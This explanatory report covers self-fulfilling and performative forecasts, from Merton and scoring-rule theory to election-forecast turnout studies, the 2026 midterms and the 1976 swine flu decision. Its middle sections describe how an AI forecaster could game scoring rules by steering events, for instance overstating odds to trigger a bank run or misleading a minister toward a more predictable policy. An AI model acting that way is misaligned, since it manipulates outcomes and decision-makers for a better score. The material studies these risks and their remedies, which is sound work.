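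Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a belief that starts out false and leads people to act in a way that makes it true. The prophet can then cite the outcome as proof of having been right all along, which Merton called a "reign of error". His main real-world example was American trade unions that excluded Black workers on the grounds that they broke strikes. Exclusion left many of them with little other work, so they did break strikes, which seemed to confirm the charge. Merton countered that Black strikebreakers virtually disappeared from industries where the unions had let Black workers in.

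That comparison was possible because different unions acted on different beliefs. If a whole country acts on one AI forecast, researchers have no second group to compare it with.

Merton noted that predictions about nature don't have this problem, since forecasting the return of Halley's comet doesn't alter its orbit. He also mentioned the opposite case, a "suicidal prophecy" that changes behaviour so much that it fails to come true.

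### Whether a public forecast can be right

In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that any economic forecast with authority and reach would cause economic activity that changed the outcome (recounted in Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, *Performative Prediction*, 2023). He concluded that economic theory and statistics alone could never produce valid forecasts, and he thought the difficulty applied to social predictions in general.

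Forecasters can try to correct for people's reactions before publishing. But the corrected forecast will cause a different reaction, which calls for another correction, and this process may never end.

In 1954, Herbert Simon and, separately, Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, showed that they can. Simon was interested in elections, where a poll might draw voters to the leader or to the underdog, and Grunberg and Modigliani in prices. Their argument uses what is now known as a response function, the rule that gives the real chance of an event for each probability that could be published. If $p$ is the published probability and $R(p)$ the real chance that results, the forecast is accurate when

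$$R(p) = p.$$

Mathematicians call a published probability a fixed point if it equals the real chance after people have reacted to it. A graph shows why one exists. Suppose a square has the published probability along the bottom, from 0 to 1, and the real chance up the side, also from 0 to 1. The two are equal along the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. The response function is a line across the square from left to right. It starts on or above the diagonal, because the real chance can't be below 0, and ends on or below it, because the real chance can't exceed 1. If the line has no breaks, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and the published probability at that point equals the real chance.

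Suppose an outbreak has an 80% chance if nobody takes precautions, and each ten points on the published forecast lead to enough precautions to cut the chance by six points. Then

$$R(p) = 0.8 - 0.6p.$$

If the health agency publishes 80%, the real chance falls to 32%, because 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.32. If it then publishes 32%, people relax and the chance rises to about 61%. The only accurate forecast is 50%, because 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5.

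But publishing the accurate forecast leaves a 50% chance of an outbreak, while publishing the inaccurate 80% would have cut it to 32%. An agency that wants to prevent outbreaks therefore has a reason to exaggerate, at least until people notice and stop believing it. A government that judges its forecasters only by accuracy gives them a reason to publish 50% instead, implicitly putting a good forecasting record ahead of preventing outbreaks.

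The proof shows that an accurate forecast exists, but a forecaster still has to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that finding it requires knowing the whole response function, including how far people will believe the forecast. In the outbreak example, if people reacted half as strongly, the accurate forecast would be about 62% instead of 50%. Hardly anyone can say how strongly a population will react to an AI's estimate about a new disease.

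The proof also assumes that the outcome changes smoothly with the forecast, without sudden jumps. Suppose a government closes the schools as soon as the published chance of an outbreak reaches 50%, and this cuts the real chance from 80% to 20%. Any forecast below 50% is then too low and any forecast of 50% or more is too high, so no published forecast can be accurate. According to *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023), the sociologist Richard Henshel thought smooth responses so unrealistic that the 1954 result would rarely apply. His objection seems too strong for crowds, because a million people with slightly different thresholds produce a nearly smooth response. It is much more convincing when one institution ties its decision to a single threshold, as an emergency plan might.

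Economists found other exceptions. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, used a model of a whole economy under uncertainty to show that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved. We can safely expect one to exist only if the prediction is based on a very narrow class of data. This condition is a problem for AI forecasters, whose main advantage is that they can draw on a very wide range of data.

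### One question with several accurate answers

Self-fulfilling forecasts cause a different problem, because there may be too many accurate numbers. Suppose the chance that a bank fails depends on the published forecast as follows:

$$R(p) = \begin{cases} 0.1 & \text{if } p < 0.4 \\ 0.1 + 4(p - 0.4) & \text{if } 0.4 \le p \le 0.6 \\ 0.9 & \text{if } p > 0.6 \end{cases}$$

Depositors stay calm if the forecast is below 40%, panic if it is above 60%, and become steadily more nervous in between. The real chance is 10% when they are calm and 90% when they panic, and between those levels it rises 4 percentage points for each point the forecast rises. Forecasts of 10%, 50% and 90% are therefore all accurate. A forecast of 50% is 10 points above the 40% threshold, so the real chance is 0.1 + 4 × 0.1 = 0.5.

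The forecaster therefore decides what happens to the bank, whether or not anyone intended that. If an AI publishes 10% for each of 100 such banks, about ten will fail. If it publishes 90% for each, about ninety will fail. The AI is perfectly calibrated either way, so an auditor who compares the forecasts with the outcomes would find nothing wrong, even though publishing 90% caused about eighty more banks to fail. This is worse than Merton's rumour in one respect. The rumour was false when it started, so someone with access to the bank's accounts could have refuted it, whereas a forecast of 90% becomes true as soon as people believe it.

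People's reactions can defeat a forecast or fulfil it, depending on what they want. Palacio-Vera calls people "hermits" if they do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers who avoid a road they expect to be busy, and "trackers" if they do the same as they expect others to do, like depositors in a bank run. In his model, if a large enough share of the group are hermits, an accurate public forecast is possible whenever an accurate private one is, even if the forecaster doesn't know how many people believe it. People revise their expectations after each mistake, and those expectations gradually settle.

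If everyone in a group is a tracker who fully believes the forecaster, a public forecast can come true through the forecaster's credibility alone, even if the forecaster couldn't have predicted the outcome in private. This makes de facto authority particularly risky on questions about panics, runs and arms races.

### Retraining on the results

An apparently simple solution is for AI developers to keep retraining the system on new data until its forecasts match what happens. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) worked out when this succeeds in *Performative Prediction*. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome being predicted. A bank that expects a borrower to default, for example, may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

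Research on performative prediction distinguishes two standards for a good forecast. A forecast is performatively stable if no other forecast would have scored better on the outcomes that followed its publication. It is performatively optimal if no other forecast would score better when each is scored on the outcomes that would follow its own publication. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that in general neither property implies the other.

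Under the Brier score, a forecast of a single probability is stable exactly when it is accurate. In the bank example, the stable forecasts are 10%, 50% and 90%. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because a forecaster at one of them never sees data that contradict its forecast. If a system publishes 90% and nine banks in ten then fail, those results can't show that a forecast of 10% would have been just as accurate.

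In its simplest form, retraining means publishing a number, observing how often the event happens, and publishing that frequency next time. In the outbreak example, an agency that starts at 80% would next publish 32%, then 61%, 44%, 54% and 48%, getting closer to 50% each time. The error shrinks because a one-point change in the forecast moves the real chance by only 0.6 points.

If people react more strongly than that, retraining can make the forecast worse. Suppose each point added to the forecast cuts the real chance by 1.2 points, and 50% is again the accurate number. An agency that starts at 60% would then publish 38%, 64%, 33% and 71%, moving further from 50% with every correction. In the self-fulfilling example, the result depends on the first forecast. Starting at 52% leads to 58%, then 82%, then 90%, while starting at 48% leads to 42%, then 18%, then 10%. Good forecasters can easily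 disagree by four points, and in this example that difference determines whether most of the banks survive.

Perdomo and colleagues proved more generally that retraining converges to a single stable point if a small change in the model causes a small enough change in the data, relative to how sharply the accuracy measure penalises errors. For a single probability scored with the Brier score, the condition is that a one-point change in the forecast always moves the real chance by less than one point. They also showed that, under similar conditions, stable and optimal forecasts lie close together.

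The theorem assumes that the same forecast always produces the same reaction. That is reasonable for a bank assessing thousands of similar loans every month, but much less so for a government facing its second pandemic in a century, partly because the public may have learned from the first one to ignore the forecast.

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that a forecaster who can choose between forecasts at random can always learn to make approximately calibrated ones, even if the response changes abruptly at some forecast. This requires weaker assumptions than the earlier result, but calibrated forecasts can still be far from the true probabilities. In the school-closure example, the forecaster could publish 49.9% half the time and 50% the other half. The outbreak would happen 80% of the time after the lower forecast and 20% after the higher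 one, or 50% overall. Anyone who rounded the forecasts to the nearest percentage point would find perfect calibration, although every forecast was wrong by about 30 points.

Perdomo also showed that a forecaster can pass every test of calibration while explaining none of the variation in outcomes. In the bank example, an AI that publishes 50% for every bank is exactly right about the chances, but its forecasts don't help depositors tell which banks will fail, and its expected score is the worst that any forecast could get. Even this kind of calibration takes a lot of data to learn. The guaranteed error shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so cutting it from ten points to one takes a hundred times as many cases.

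### Scores that reward a predictable world

The Brier score normally rewards honesty, because the forecaster can't reduce the part of the expected score that is due to luck. But if the forecast influences the event, the real chance becomes $R(p)$, and the expected score becomes

$$(p - R(p))^2 + R(p)\,(1 - R(p)).$$

The second part of the score used to be outside the forecaster's control, but now the forecaster can reduce it by pushing the event towards near-certainty in either direction. In the bank example, publishing 10% or 90% gives an expected score of 0.09, while the equally accurate 50% gives 0.25. A forecaster rewarded for a low score should avoid 50%, but it has no reason to prefer the forecast that saves the banks, because both extremes score the same. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use "learning" for improving a score by understanding the world as it is, and "steering" for improving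 it by changing the world.

A forecaster can even gain by being inaccurate. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. The real chance is

$$R(p) = p - 1.5\,(p - 0.1)(p - 0.6)(p - 0.9),$$

so 10%, 60% and 90% are all accurate. None of them gives the best Brier score. Publishing 10% or 90% has an expected score of 0.09. If the AI announces that a run is certain, the real chance rises to 94.6% and the expected score improves to 0.054. A newspaper that rewarded its AI purely for accuracy would in this case be rewarding it for starting a bank run and overstating how likely the run was.

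Even when only one forecast is accurate, a forecaster can still score better by publishing a different one. In an example adapted from Perdomo and colleagues, the real chance is 0.6 + 0.2p, where p is the published forecast. The only accurate forecast is 75%, with an expected score of 0.1875 (lower is better). A forecaster who publishes 83% raises the real chance to about 77% and scores slightly better, at 0.183. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that every scoring rule that normally rewards honesty will reward an inaccurate forecast for some response function, meaning some way the real chance depends on the forecast. Under fairly mild assumptions about smooth response functions drawn at random, the best-scoring forecast is almost never accurate unless it is 0 or 100%.

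Changing the scoring rule is only a partial solution. For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues found rules that make the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to accurate, provided there is a known limit on how strongly people react to the forecast. But under these rules, the same small error might cost a human expert a few cents near 50% and millions of dollars near 67%. An AI trained with such a rule could become careless about probabilities near 50%. For questions with three or more possible outcomes, such as which of three parties will lead the next government, no rule can guarantee arbitrarily small errors.

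They also simulated simple, randomly generated response functions and found that errors of more than 5 to 10% were common. Those functions often gave the forecaster a lot of influence, so the simulations show what could happen with a powerful forecaster, not what today's forecasters do.

### How an AI could come to steer

Today's AI forecasters mostly learn from questions about past events, which their answers can't change, so their training doesn't directly reward steering events. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists ways steering could still arise. A system might compare several possible forecasts and pick the one with the best expected score. It might learn from historical questions to seek good scores, then keep doing so once its answers can influence events. Competition between companies could also favour steering, even if no system was trying to do it.

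The last route requires the least AI capability. Suppose two AI systems have exactly the same information, but one tends to give confident forecasts and the other tends to stay near 50%. On questions like the bank example, the confident system will score better, with 0.09 against 0.25. A company that keeps whichever version has the better live record will therefore keep the one that pushes events to extremes, and its engineers will reasonably believe they have picked the better forecaster.

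The AI researcher Abram Demski's story about a prediction machine, the Predict-O-Matic, started a discussion of whether such a machine would have to understand its own role to make self-fulfilling forecasts. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*, a reply to the story, argues that it wouldn't. The machine only has to notice that something in the world makes predictions that always seem to come true. If it then keeps adjusting its account of the future until the account seems plausible, it can settle on a self-fulfilling forecast without recognising that it is the source of those predictions. This could plausibly happen in AI systems that search the web, because they can read news reports of earlier AI forecasts and treat them as evidence.

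All of this evidence comes from proofs, hypothetical examples and small simulations. None of it shows a commercial AI forecaster steering a public event. Outsiders would find such steering hard to detect, because its main visible effect is that the forecasts turn out to be accurate.

### Removing the reward for steering

One remedy is to train the system to improve its forecast while treating the outcome as fixed. Training then favors the number that best fits the world as it will be after publication, rather than the number that would make the world easiest to forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues describe several training methods that work this way and lead to accurate or nearly accurate forecasts. *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* is named after the technique involved, which blocks the part of the training signal that runs through the forecast's effect on the world. *Conditioning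 Predictive Models* (2023) describes a related property called myopia. A myopic system makes each forecast as accurate as possible and doesn't shape early forecasts to make later ones easier.

These methods remove the incentive to exaggerate, but they aren't a good way to choose between several accurate forecasts. The choice depends on accidents, such as where training started or the difference between 48% and 52% in the bank example. Someone would still have to decide that a 10% chance of failure is better than a 90% chance, because an accuracy score doesn't measure which outcome is better.

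Prediction markets offer some protection against forecasters steering the events they predict, if no trader is large. Oesterheld and colleagues showed that prices then settle near an accurate forecast, because a small trader can't move the price much and so gains little by trying to steer the event. The protection weakens if a few AI systems do most of the trading.

Another approach is to ask for a conditional forecast for each way people might respond. If an AI forecasts the chance of a bank failure with and without a government guarantee, the government's response can no longer make either forecast wrong. But the AI can influence which option the government picks. Suppose a minister wants the policy most likely to succeed, and the real chances are 50% for policy A and 25% for policy B. A forecaster judged by its Brier score on the chosen policy, where lower is better, expects 0.25 if the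 minister picks A and 0.19 if the minister picks B, because B's failure is easier to predict. It can get the better score by claiming that A has only a 20% chance, so that the minister picks B.

Hudson's solution is to have at least two forecasters and score each one against the other. Each forecaster's score is its own accuracy minus its rival's, so one gains exactly what the other loses. If the minister picks the more predictable policy, both forecasters benefit equally and the benefit cancels out. A forecaster who claims 20% for policy A now risks losing to a rival who says 50% and persuades the minister. Hudson proved that in equilibrium the minister picks the best policy and gets honest forecasts for it. He also proved that no other kind of symmetric scoring can achieve this, where symmetric means that the scoring doesn't depend on anyone specifying which outcomes are good.

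He tested the idea in an artificial environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. Models trained alone learned to steer the decision-maker towards predictable actions. Their accuracy improved for the actions chosen but eventually fell across all actions, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With competitive scoring, both accuracy and results kept improving. Competitive training also reduced steering in models that had already learned it.

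This is probably the most promising remedy when a government commissions its own forecasts, because the government can set the scoring rule. It is less useful for forecasts that companies sell to the public. Those companies' rewards come from customers, and they can all gain at once if the world becomes more predictable and their forecasts look more accurate as a result. Hudson's proofs also assume that all forecasters know the true probabilities, although competitive training still worked in his experiments when it used two differing predictions from the same model.

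### When the effect is too small to matter

For many questions, publishing a forecast doesn't affect the outcome. It can't change the weather, and it can't change an election if nobody sees the forecast before the polls close. A private forecast can still affect events through the decisions of the person who receives it, but not through the public's reaction.

In other cases the effect depends on how many people act on the forecast and how much power they have over the outcome. In the outbreak example, publishing a forecast of 80% reduced the real chance to 32% when everybody reacted. If only one person in ten reacts, and the effect shrinks in proportion, the real chance is about 75%. If one in a hundred reacts, it is 79.5%, and the forecaster can safely ignore the effect.

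The incentive to steer shrinks in the same way. For yes-or-no questions, the results of Oesterheld and colleagues imply that the forecast with the best Brier score differs from the real chance by at most

$$s \times |p - 0.5|,$$

where $s$ is the most that the real chance can move for each point on the forecast. If a ten-point change in the forecast moves the real chance by a tenth of a point, $s$ is 0.01. A forecaster who publishes 90% in pursuit of a good score is then wrong by at most 0.4 points, which is far less than the ordinary error of even the best forecasters. But when a response function has several accurate forecasts, as in the bank example, $s$ is at least 1 somewhere, and the formula offers little comfort.

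$s$ is probably very small for most of the questions on which AI forecasters have built their records, because hardly anybody changes their behaviour after reading an AI's estimate of Tesla's quarterly deliveries. It could be much larger for a run on a bank whose depositors all watch the same forecast. A company can't estimate $s$ from a benchmark, and $s$ may rise as more people trust the forecasts. The most direct way to measure it is to show different forecasts to different groups and compare what they do, which is feasible for small decisions but very hard for a war.

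## Election forecasts and the behaviour of voters and officials

Reactions to a published probability are easier to study in elections than in wars, because each person simply chooses whether to vote. The best-known experiments are in *Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2020), which argues that stating a forecast as a chance of winning makes an election look more settled than it is and keeps some people from voting.

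A standard model of voting gives a reason to expect this. A person votes if

$$P \times B + D > C,$$

where $P$ is the chance that one vote decides the result, $B$ is the benefit of winning, $D$ is the sense of duty and $C$ is the cost of voting. A forecast of an easy win lowers $P$. Since $P$ is tiny in any large election, this might seem not to matter. The statistician Andrew Gelman disagrees in *so what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout* (2020). If the electorate doubles, one vote is about half as likely to decide the result, but the result affects twice as many people. Voters who care about all those people therefore still have more reason to vote when the race is close.

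### How a small lead becomes a high chance

Forecasters usually estimate a candidate's share of the vote first and then work out the chance of winning. If their errors follow a bell curve and there are two candidates,

$$\text{chance of winning} = \Phi\left(\frac{\text{expected share} - 50}{\text{standard error}}\right).$$

In Gelman's example, a candidate has 52% of the vote with a standard error (the typical size of the estimate's error) of 2 points. She is one standard error above a tie, so her chance of winning is $\Phi(1)$, or 84%, where $\Phi$ gives the fraction of a bell curve below a given number of standard errors. Newspapers used to report the same figures as 52% with a margin of error of 4 points and call the race a statistical dead heat.

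A candidate's forecast chance of winning depends heavily on how wrong the forecaster thinks the polls could be. An expected vote share of 52% gives a 98% chance if the standard error is 1 point, but a 69% chance if it is 4 points. Westwood and colleagues cite research showing that the real errors of polls are often about twice as large as the sampling errors they report, so a forecaster who relies on the reported errors can easily publish a chance that is far too high. Small changes in expected vote share can also change the chance a lot. Gelman's *The election is coming* gives an example from 2012, when a shift of 0.4 points in Barack Obama's expected vote share moved his chance of winning by 10 points.

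### What voters make of the odds

In the first experiment, 4,151 people read about an invented Senate race in which candidate A shared most of their views. Some saw A's expected vote share, some saw A's chance of winning, and some saw both. People who read that A would get 55% of the vote expected A to get 56.5% on average. Those who read that A had the equivalent 87% chance of winning expected A to get 64.6% of the vote, which would be a landslide.

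Some people confused the chance of winning with the vote share. Of those who saw only the chance of winning, 8.6% gave almost exactly that figure as the vote share. Across the whole experiment, 38% gave the same answer for both, although 17% had answered 50% twice.

Nate Silver thought the paper shouldn't have been published. He objected that people were underconfident, and on one measure the data support him, because people who saw the 87% chance put A's chance of victory at only 69.9%. The political scientist Matt Grossman suggested that people lower the probability in their heads but still picture a landslide. That fits the numbers, since they also expected A to get 64.6% of the vote. But the two answers are inconsistent, because anyone who expects a candidate to get that share should think her almost certain to win. The survey can't show which belief affects whether people vote.

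The second experiment was a game with real money. Each of 1,171 people started with $15 and played five rounds on one of two teams. Voting cost $1 and supposedly improved the team's chances, and each player gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it lost. Before players decided whether to vote, the researchers showed them a randomly chosen vote share and chance of winning. A chance of winning 20 points away from 50% reduced voting by 3.4 percentage points, and a chance 40 points away reduced it by 6.9.

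Westwood and colleagues found no detectable effect of forecast vote shares on turnout, but their estimate was very imprecise because the shares only ranged from 40% to 60%. For each point away from 50%, the estimated effect was nearly as large for vote shares (0.13 points of turnout) as for chances of winning (0.17 points). Chances of winning may discourage voters mainly because they are further from 50% than vote shares are. That would still matter in real elections, where a 52% vote share can correspond to an 84% chance of winning.

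The game left out campaigns, neighbours and most of the sense of duty to vote, and its designers acknowledge that it didn't measure real votes. Oleg Urminsky and Lucy Shen ran four similar studies and found no significant effect on whether people intended to vote. The studies had only 854 participants in total, so they could have missed a small effect. Westwood's team replied that surveys are a poor test, because about 93% of people in the team's first experiment said they would vote, whichever forecast they saw.

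Urminsky adds that vote shares also mislead people, but in the opposite direction. In the first experiment, people who saw the 55% share put the chance of victory at 59.6%, when it was 87%. An editor who prints only the share will therefore make the race look closer than it is.

### Turnout and bandwagons in real elections

The largest effect on turnout comes from a natural experiment in France. Until a reform changed the voting times, voters in some overseas territories went to the polls after exit polls had come out. A 2015 study by Rebecca Morton and colleagues, summarised by Westwood and colleagues, found that the exit polls had reduced turnout by 12 percentage points. That is probably close to the most a forecast could do, because an exit poll leaves little doubt about the winner, while an 84% forecast a week before the vote leaves real doubt. When American television networks called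 presidential elections before voting had ended on the West Coast, turnout there generally fell by much less.

Field experiments give mixed results. Telephone calls describing polls that showed a close race raised turnout among the people who answered, but postcards with a similar message had no effect, perhaps because few people read them. In American surveys from 1952 to 2016, people who expected one candidate to "win by quite a bit" were about 2.5% less likely to vote, even after the researchers allowed for past voting and the actual margin. People who care less about politics may still be more likely both to expect a landslide and to stay at home. Pew Research Center notes that not all studies find higher turnout when the result is uncertain.

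Forecasts could also change whom people vote for. A bandwagon effect draws voters to the likely winner, and an underdog effect draws them to the likely loser. Morton and colleagues found a bandwagon effect in the French territories, where people who voted after the exit polls were more likely to choose the expected winner. In the American game, players abstained about equally whether their team was ahead or behind, but they couldn't change teams, so the game didn't test either effect on choice of candidate. There is less evidence for an underdog effect, though it could exist among some voters while a bandwagon effect among others hides it in the average.

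### Whether a forecast could decide an election

A forecast that discourages voting can change the result only if it keeps a larger share of one side's supporters at home. Westwood and colleagues think this may have happened in 2016, when forecasts gave Hillary Clinton a 70% to 99% chance of winning and mostly reached people on the left. In their *Response to FiveThirtyEight’s Podcast about our paper, “Projecting confidence”*, they accept that their work can't definitively show whether forecasts played a decisive role.

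Gelman's rough case for concern is that people who follow forecasts might be 5% less likely to vote, and two thirds of them might be Democrats. The game would predict a drop of about 5% for an 80% forecast. If 30 of every 100 voters follow forecasts, 20 of them Democrats and 10 Republicans, the Democrats would lose one vote and the Republicans half a vote, shifting the margin by about half a percentage point.

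In 2016, Clinton lost Michigan by 0.2 percentage points, Pennsylvania by 0.7 and Wisconsin by 0.8. A half-point shift in the margin would have won her Michigan but not the presidency. A shift large enough to win her all three states would have required nearly half of all voters to follow forecasts. If the effect on real voters is a fifth of the effect in the game, the margin would shift by only 0.1 points.

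Under the same assumptions, such a forecast would be only slightly self-defeating. Publishing it would reduce a candidate's share of the vote from 52% to about 51.8% and their chance of winning from 84% to about 81%, a smaller change than the ordinary disagreement between forecasters.

Urminsky also points out that a forecast hardly misleads anyone when a race is very close, because the chance of winning is then near 50% too. The forecasts that mislead people most usually involve leads too large for a few abstentions to overturn. Forecasts are therefore most likely to change the result when the forecaster is confident and wrong.

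### Officials and donors

One official's reaction to a forecast can matter more than the reactions of many voters. Eleven days before the 2016 election, the FBI director James Comey wrote to Congress that the bureau was looking again at Hillary Clinton's emails. According to Westwood and colleagues, he later said he felt a duty to write the letter because he was certain she would win. He was more tentative in a 2018 interview with ABC News, saying he didn't remember consciously thinking about her lead but believed it must have been a factor.

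The exact probability could matter to someone in his position. Suppose staying silent would do 10 units of harm if the candidate won and the public then learned what the official had hidden, and no harm if she lost. Speaking out would do 8 units of harm whoever won. Silence would then be the better choice at a 70% chance of victory, when it would do 7 units of harm on average, but not at 99%, when it would do 9.9. The published forecasts of 2016 covered that range, so the decision could have depended on which website the official read.

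Comey's account suggests that a shared expectation can influence a major decision without the decision-maker noticing. It doesn't show that he relied on any particular forecast, since he was getting much the same impression from polls, journalists and colleagues. People still dispute whether Clinton lost because of the letter, but the margins in three crucial states were under one point, so it wouldn't have needed to change many votes. Westwood and colleagues also cite reports that confidence in a Clinton victory contributed to the Obama administration's muted response to Russian interference.

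Traders may have reacted to a forecasting error on election night in 2018. At about 8:15 p.m., the live model at the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight wrongly gave Republicans a 60% chance of winning the House, based on partial vote counts. Their odds on the betting site PredictIt rose above 50%, and yields on US government bonds briefly rose by 0.02 to 0.04 percentage points. The traders weren't responding to a real Republican lead, which suggests that the forecast influenced them. But some of them may have misread the same early counts themselves.

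There is much less evidence on donors. Westwood and colleagues cite a 1998 book by Diana Mutz for the claim that election coverage affects donations, but their own experiments didn't involve donors. A forecast might lead donors to abandon a candidate with a 5% chance, or to stop giving to one with a 95% chance and send the money to closer races. AI forecasts could matter most in contests too small for anyone to pay a statistician, such as a county election, where a campaign that relies on ten main donors might not survive if they all saw a forecast of 8%.

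### The 2026 midterms

On 3 November 2026, Americans elected the whole House of Representatives and about a third of the Senate. Morris (2026), in *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election*, compares the final probabilities from statistical models and prediction markets. Five of them gave these chances of a Democratic majority:

| Forecaster | Type | House | Senate |
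|---|---|---|---|
| FiftyPlusOne | Model | 98% | 79% |
| Silver Bulletin | Model | 96% | 82% |
| Polymarket | Market | 94.5% | 76% |
| Kalshi | Market | 94% | 75.5% |
| The Economist | Model | 92–93% | About 50% |

The Democrats won both chambers easily, taking at least 258 of the 435 House seats (Scripps News, *Democrats clinch House majority of at least 258 seats, largest since 1992*, 2026) and reaching 56 of the 100 Senate seats, including two independents (Hanson, *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip*, 2026).

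Morris works on FiftyPlusOne, so he is evaluating his own model. He reports that from August its forecasts of who would control each chamber beat Kalshi's on all 95 days. But those daily forecasts all concerned the same two results, and any forecaster consistently more optimistic about the Democrats than Kalshi would have had the same record. A New York Times analysis, quoted in Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026), found that markets did no better than statistical forecasts for most of the race, but did better near the end as polls went out of date. Williams (2026), in *Prediction markets vs. polls*, also found that markets mostly beat late polls at predicting the winners of several key races.

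The forecasts were less accurate about the size of the victory. On election day, Fisher (2026) wrote in *US midterms 2026* that forecasters expected Democrats to win about as many House seats as the 235 they won in 2018, or perhaps more. Four days before the vote, a market-based model by the data scientist Thomas Miller gave Republicans a 17.1% chance of keeping control of the Senate. Tully (2026) reports in *New from top data scientist's (non-AI) Senate model* that the model still had Republicans slightly ahead in Iowa and Kansas. Republicans lost both states, according to *Midterms map shows Senate before and after* (Stanton and Bickerton, 2026).

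Fisher warned that people often judge results against the expectations that forecasts set. But News From The States' *Democrats score control of US Senate in stunning midterm victory* (2026) called the Senate result a "stunning upset", even though the markets had rated it about three times as likely as the alternative. This suggests that journalists don't always defer to the odds, even when the odds are on screen every day.

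For *I Asked Ten AIs to Call the Midterms*, Wheeler (2026) told ten chatbots to read the polls and markets two weeks before the vote. All ten correctly predicted that the Democrats would win both chambers. He asked for winners rather than probabilities, so nobody can check the chatbots' calibration.

No published study appears to have measured whether AI forecasts changed anyone's vote in 2026. Voting Monitor's *2026 Senate Toss-Ups* has collected 274,931 answers that AI products gave to voters' questions, which shows what people might have read but not how they reacted. *How to Prompt an Election Forecast from Scratch* (Ebanks, 2026) reports that about 690,000 people visited the forecasting site ElectIt, staying for 1.1 minutes on average. An AI wrote the site's code, but political scientists designed the statistical model that produced the forecast.

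Chatbots probably had only a small effect. In October, 8% of American adults were using them for information about the midterms. Even if all of those people had seen a lopsided forecast, 5% of them had stayed at home because of it, and two thirds of those who stayed at home supported the same party, the margin would have moved by only about 0.13 points. A shift that size could decide a race like the one for Mississippi's Senate seat, where Stanton and Bickerton report a gap of 0.01 points with 96% of ballots counted. It wouldn't have affected control of either chamber. AI summaries in search results reach many more people, but nobody has published how often they include a probability.

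### An experiment on real voters

Researchers could measure the effect on turnout at the next national election. They would choose races in which an AI forecaster gave the leader about a 55%, 75% or 95% chance of winning, and draw names at random from the voter registers. One group would receive the AI's actual probability, another would receive the same forecast as a vote share, and a control group would receive only the date and their polling place. In races where a human forecaster had published the same probability, a fourth group could receive it under that forecaster's name, to test whether the AI label made a difference. Researchers would then check public records to see who had voted.

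If half the control group voted, an experiment on whether forecasts change turnout would need about 40,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point change, and about 160,000 to detect half a point. Ballots are secret, so a test for bandwagon effects would have to send the forecast to randomly chosen precincts and compare their official results with those of other precincts. The researchers would also have to make sure the study couldn't decide a race. A one-point drop in turnout among 40,000 people is 400 votes, which is safe if those people are spread across many states but not if they all live in one close district.

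## Epidemic and war forecasts that governments acted on

Warnings of an epidemic or a war can have much larger effects than election forecasts, because a single government can respond by vaccinating a population, closing schools or mobilising its army. Governments took such warnings seriously in five well-documented cases between 1976 and 2022. People produced all the warnings, three with help from computer models. None was a plain probability like those an AI forecaster gives. In the epidemics, others tended to leave out the experts' conditions and doubts when they repeated the figures.

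### A pandemic warning without a number

In early 1976, flu broke out among recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and one soldier died. Tests showed that he had a swine flu virus related to the one blamed for the 1918 pandemic, which killed about 500,000 Americans. Investigators found signs that up to 500 recruits had caught it, but they found no spread between people outside the base.

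According to Neustadt and Fineberg's *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), most of the government's vaccine advisers privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%. They didn't mention these figures when they met on 10 March, because they regarded them as personal judgement, not science. David Sencer, who ran the CDC, the federal disease control agency, then wrote a memo that described a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu and recommended vaccinating everyone. When the health secretary, David Mathews, asked for the probability, an official answered "Unknown."

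Mathews thought this made action inevitable, since no politician could tell voters after a pandemic that he had ignored the risk because it was only 2% or 5%. That day he wrote to the budget director that, according to projections, the virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976."

In five days, private estimates of 2% to 20% had become a certainty. Mathews had also treated two questions as one, whether the virus would spread and whether it would be as deadly as in 1918. If each had a 2% chance, the chance of another 1918 was 0.02 × 0.02, or one in 2,500, and if each had a 20% chance, it was 4%.

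On 24 March 1976, President Gerald Ford asked a room of scientists for a show of hands on whether to vaccinate the whole country against swine flu. Every hand went up, and nobody spoke when he asked for objections, although one scientist later regretted keeping quiet. Ford then asked Congress for $135 million to fund the programme. More than 40 million people had the injection between 1 October and 16 December, when officials suspended the programme. The pandemic hadn't come, and vaccinated people seemed to be developing Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare form of paralysis, more often than expected.

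A numerical probability might not have changed the decision to order vaccine. Schoenbaum, McNeil and Kavet (1976) asked experts for anonymous estimates and calculated that an epidemic could cost more than $6 billion without preventive action. If vaccination avoided half of that cost, a $135 million programme would pay for itself at any probability of an epidemic above 4.5%. This calculation leaves out side effects and the time people spent getting vaccinated, but it suggests that ordering vaccine made sense at 10% and was doubtful at 2%.

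The missing number probably did more harm later in the year. Russell Alexander, one of the advisers, had asked what evidence would make the government stockpile the vaccine instead of using it, and nobody answered. Suppose the chance of a pandemic was 10% in March, and a real pandemic had an 80% chance of causing a visible outbreak somewhere by October. After a summer with no outbreak, the chance would have fallen to

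$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.2}{0.1 \times 0.2 + 0.9} \approx 2\%.$$

That would have been a good reason to keep the vaccine in storage. But Ford's advisers had told him the probability was "unknown", which left no estimate to lower, and Neustadt and Fineberg conclude that he was stuck with his decision for as long as they told him nothing else. Stockpiling also had a risk, because immunity takes two weeks to develop and CDC staff feared that air travellers would spread the virus faster than anyone could vaccinate.

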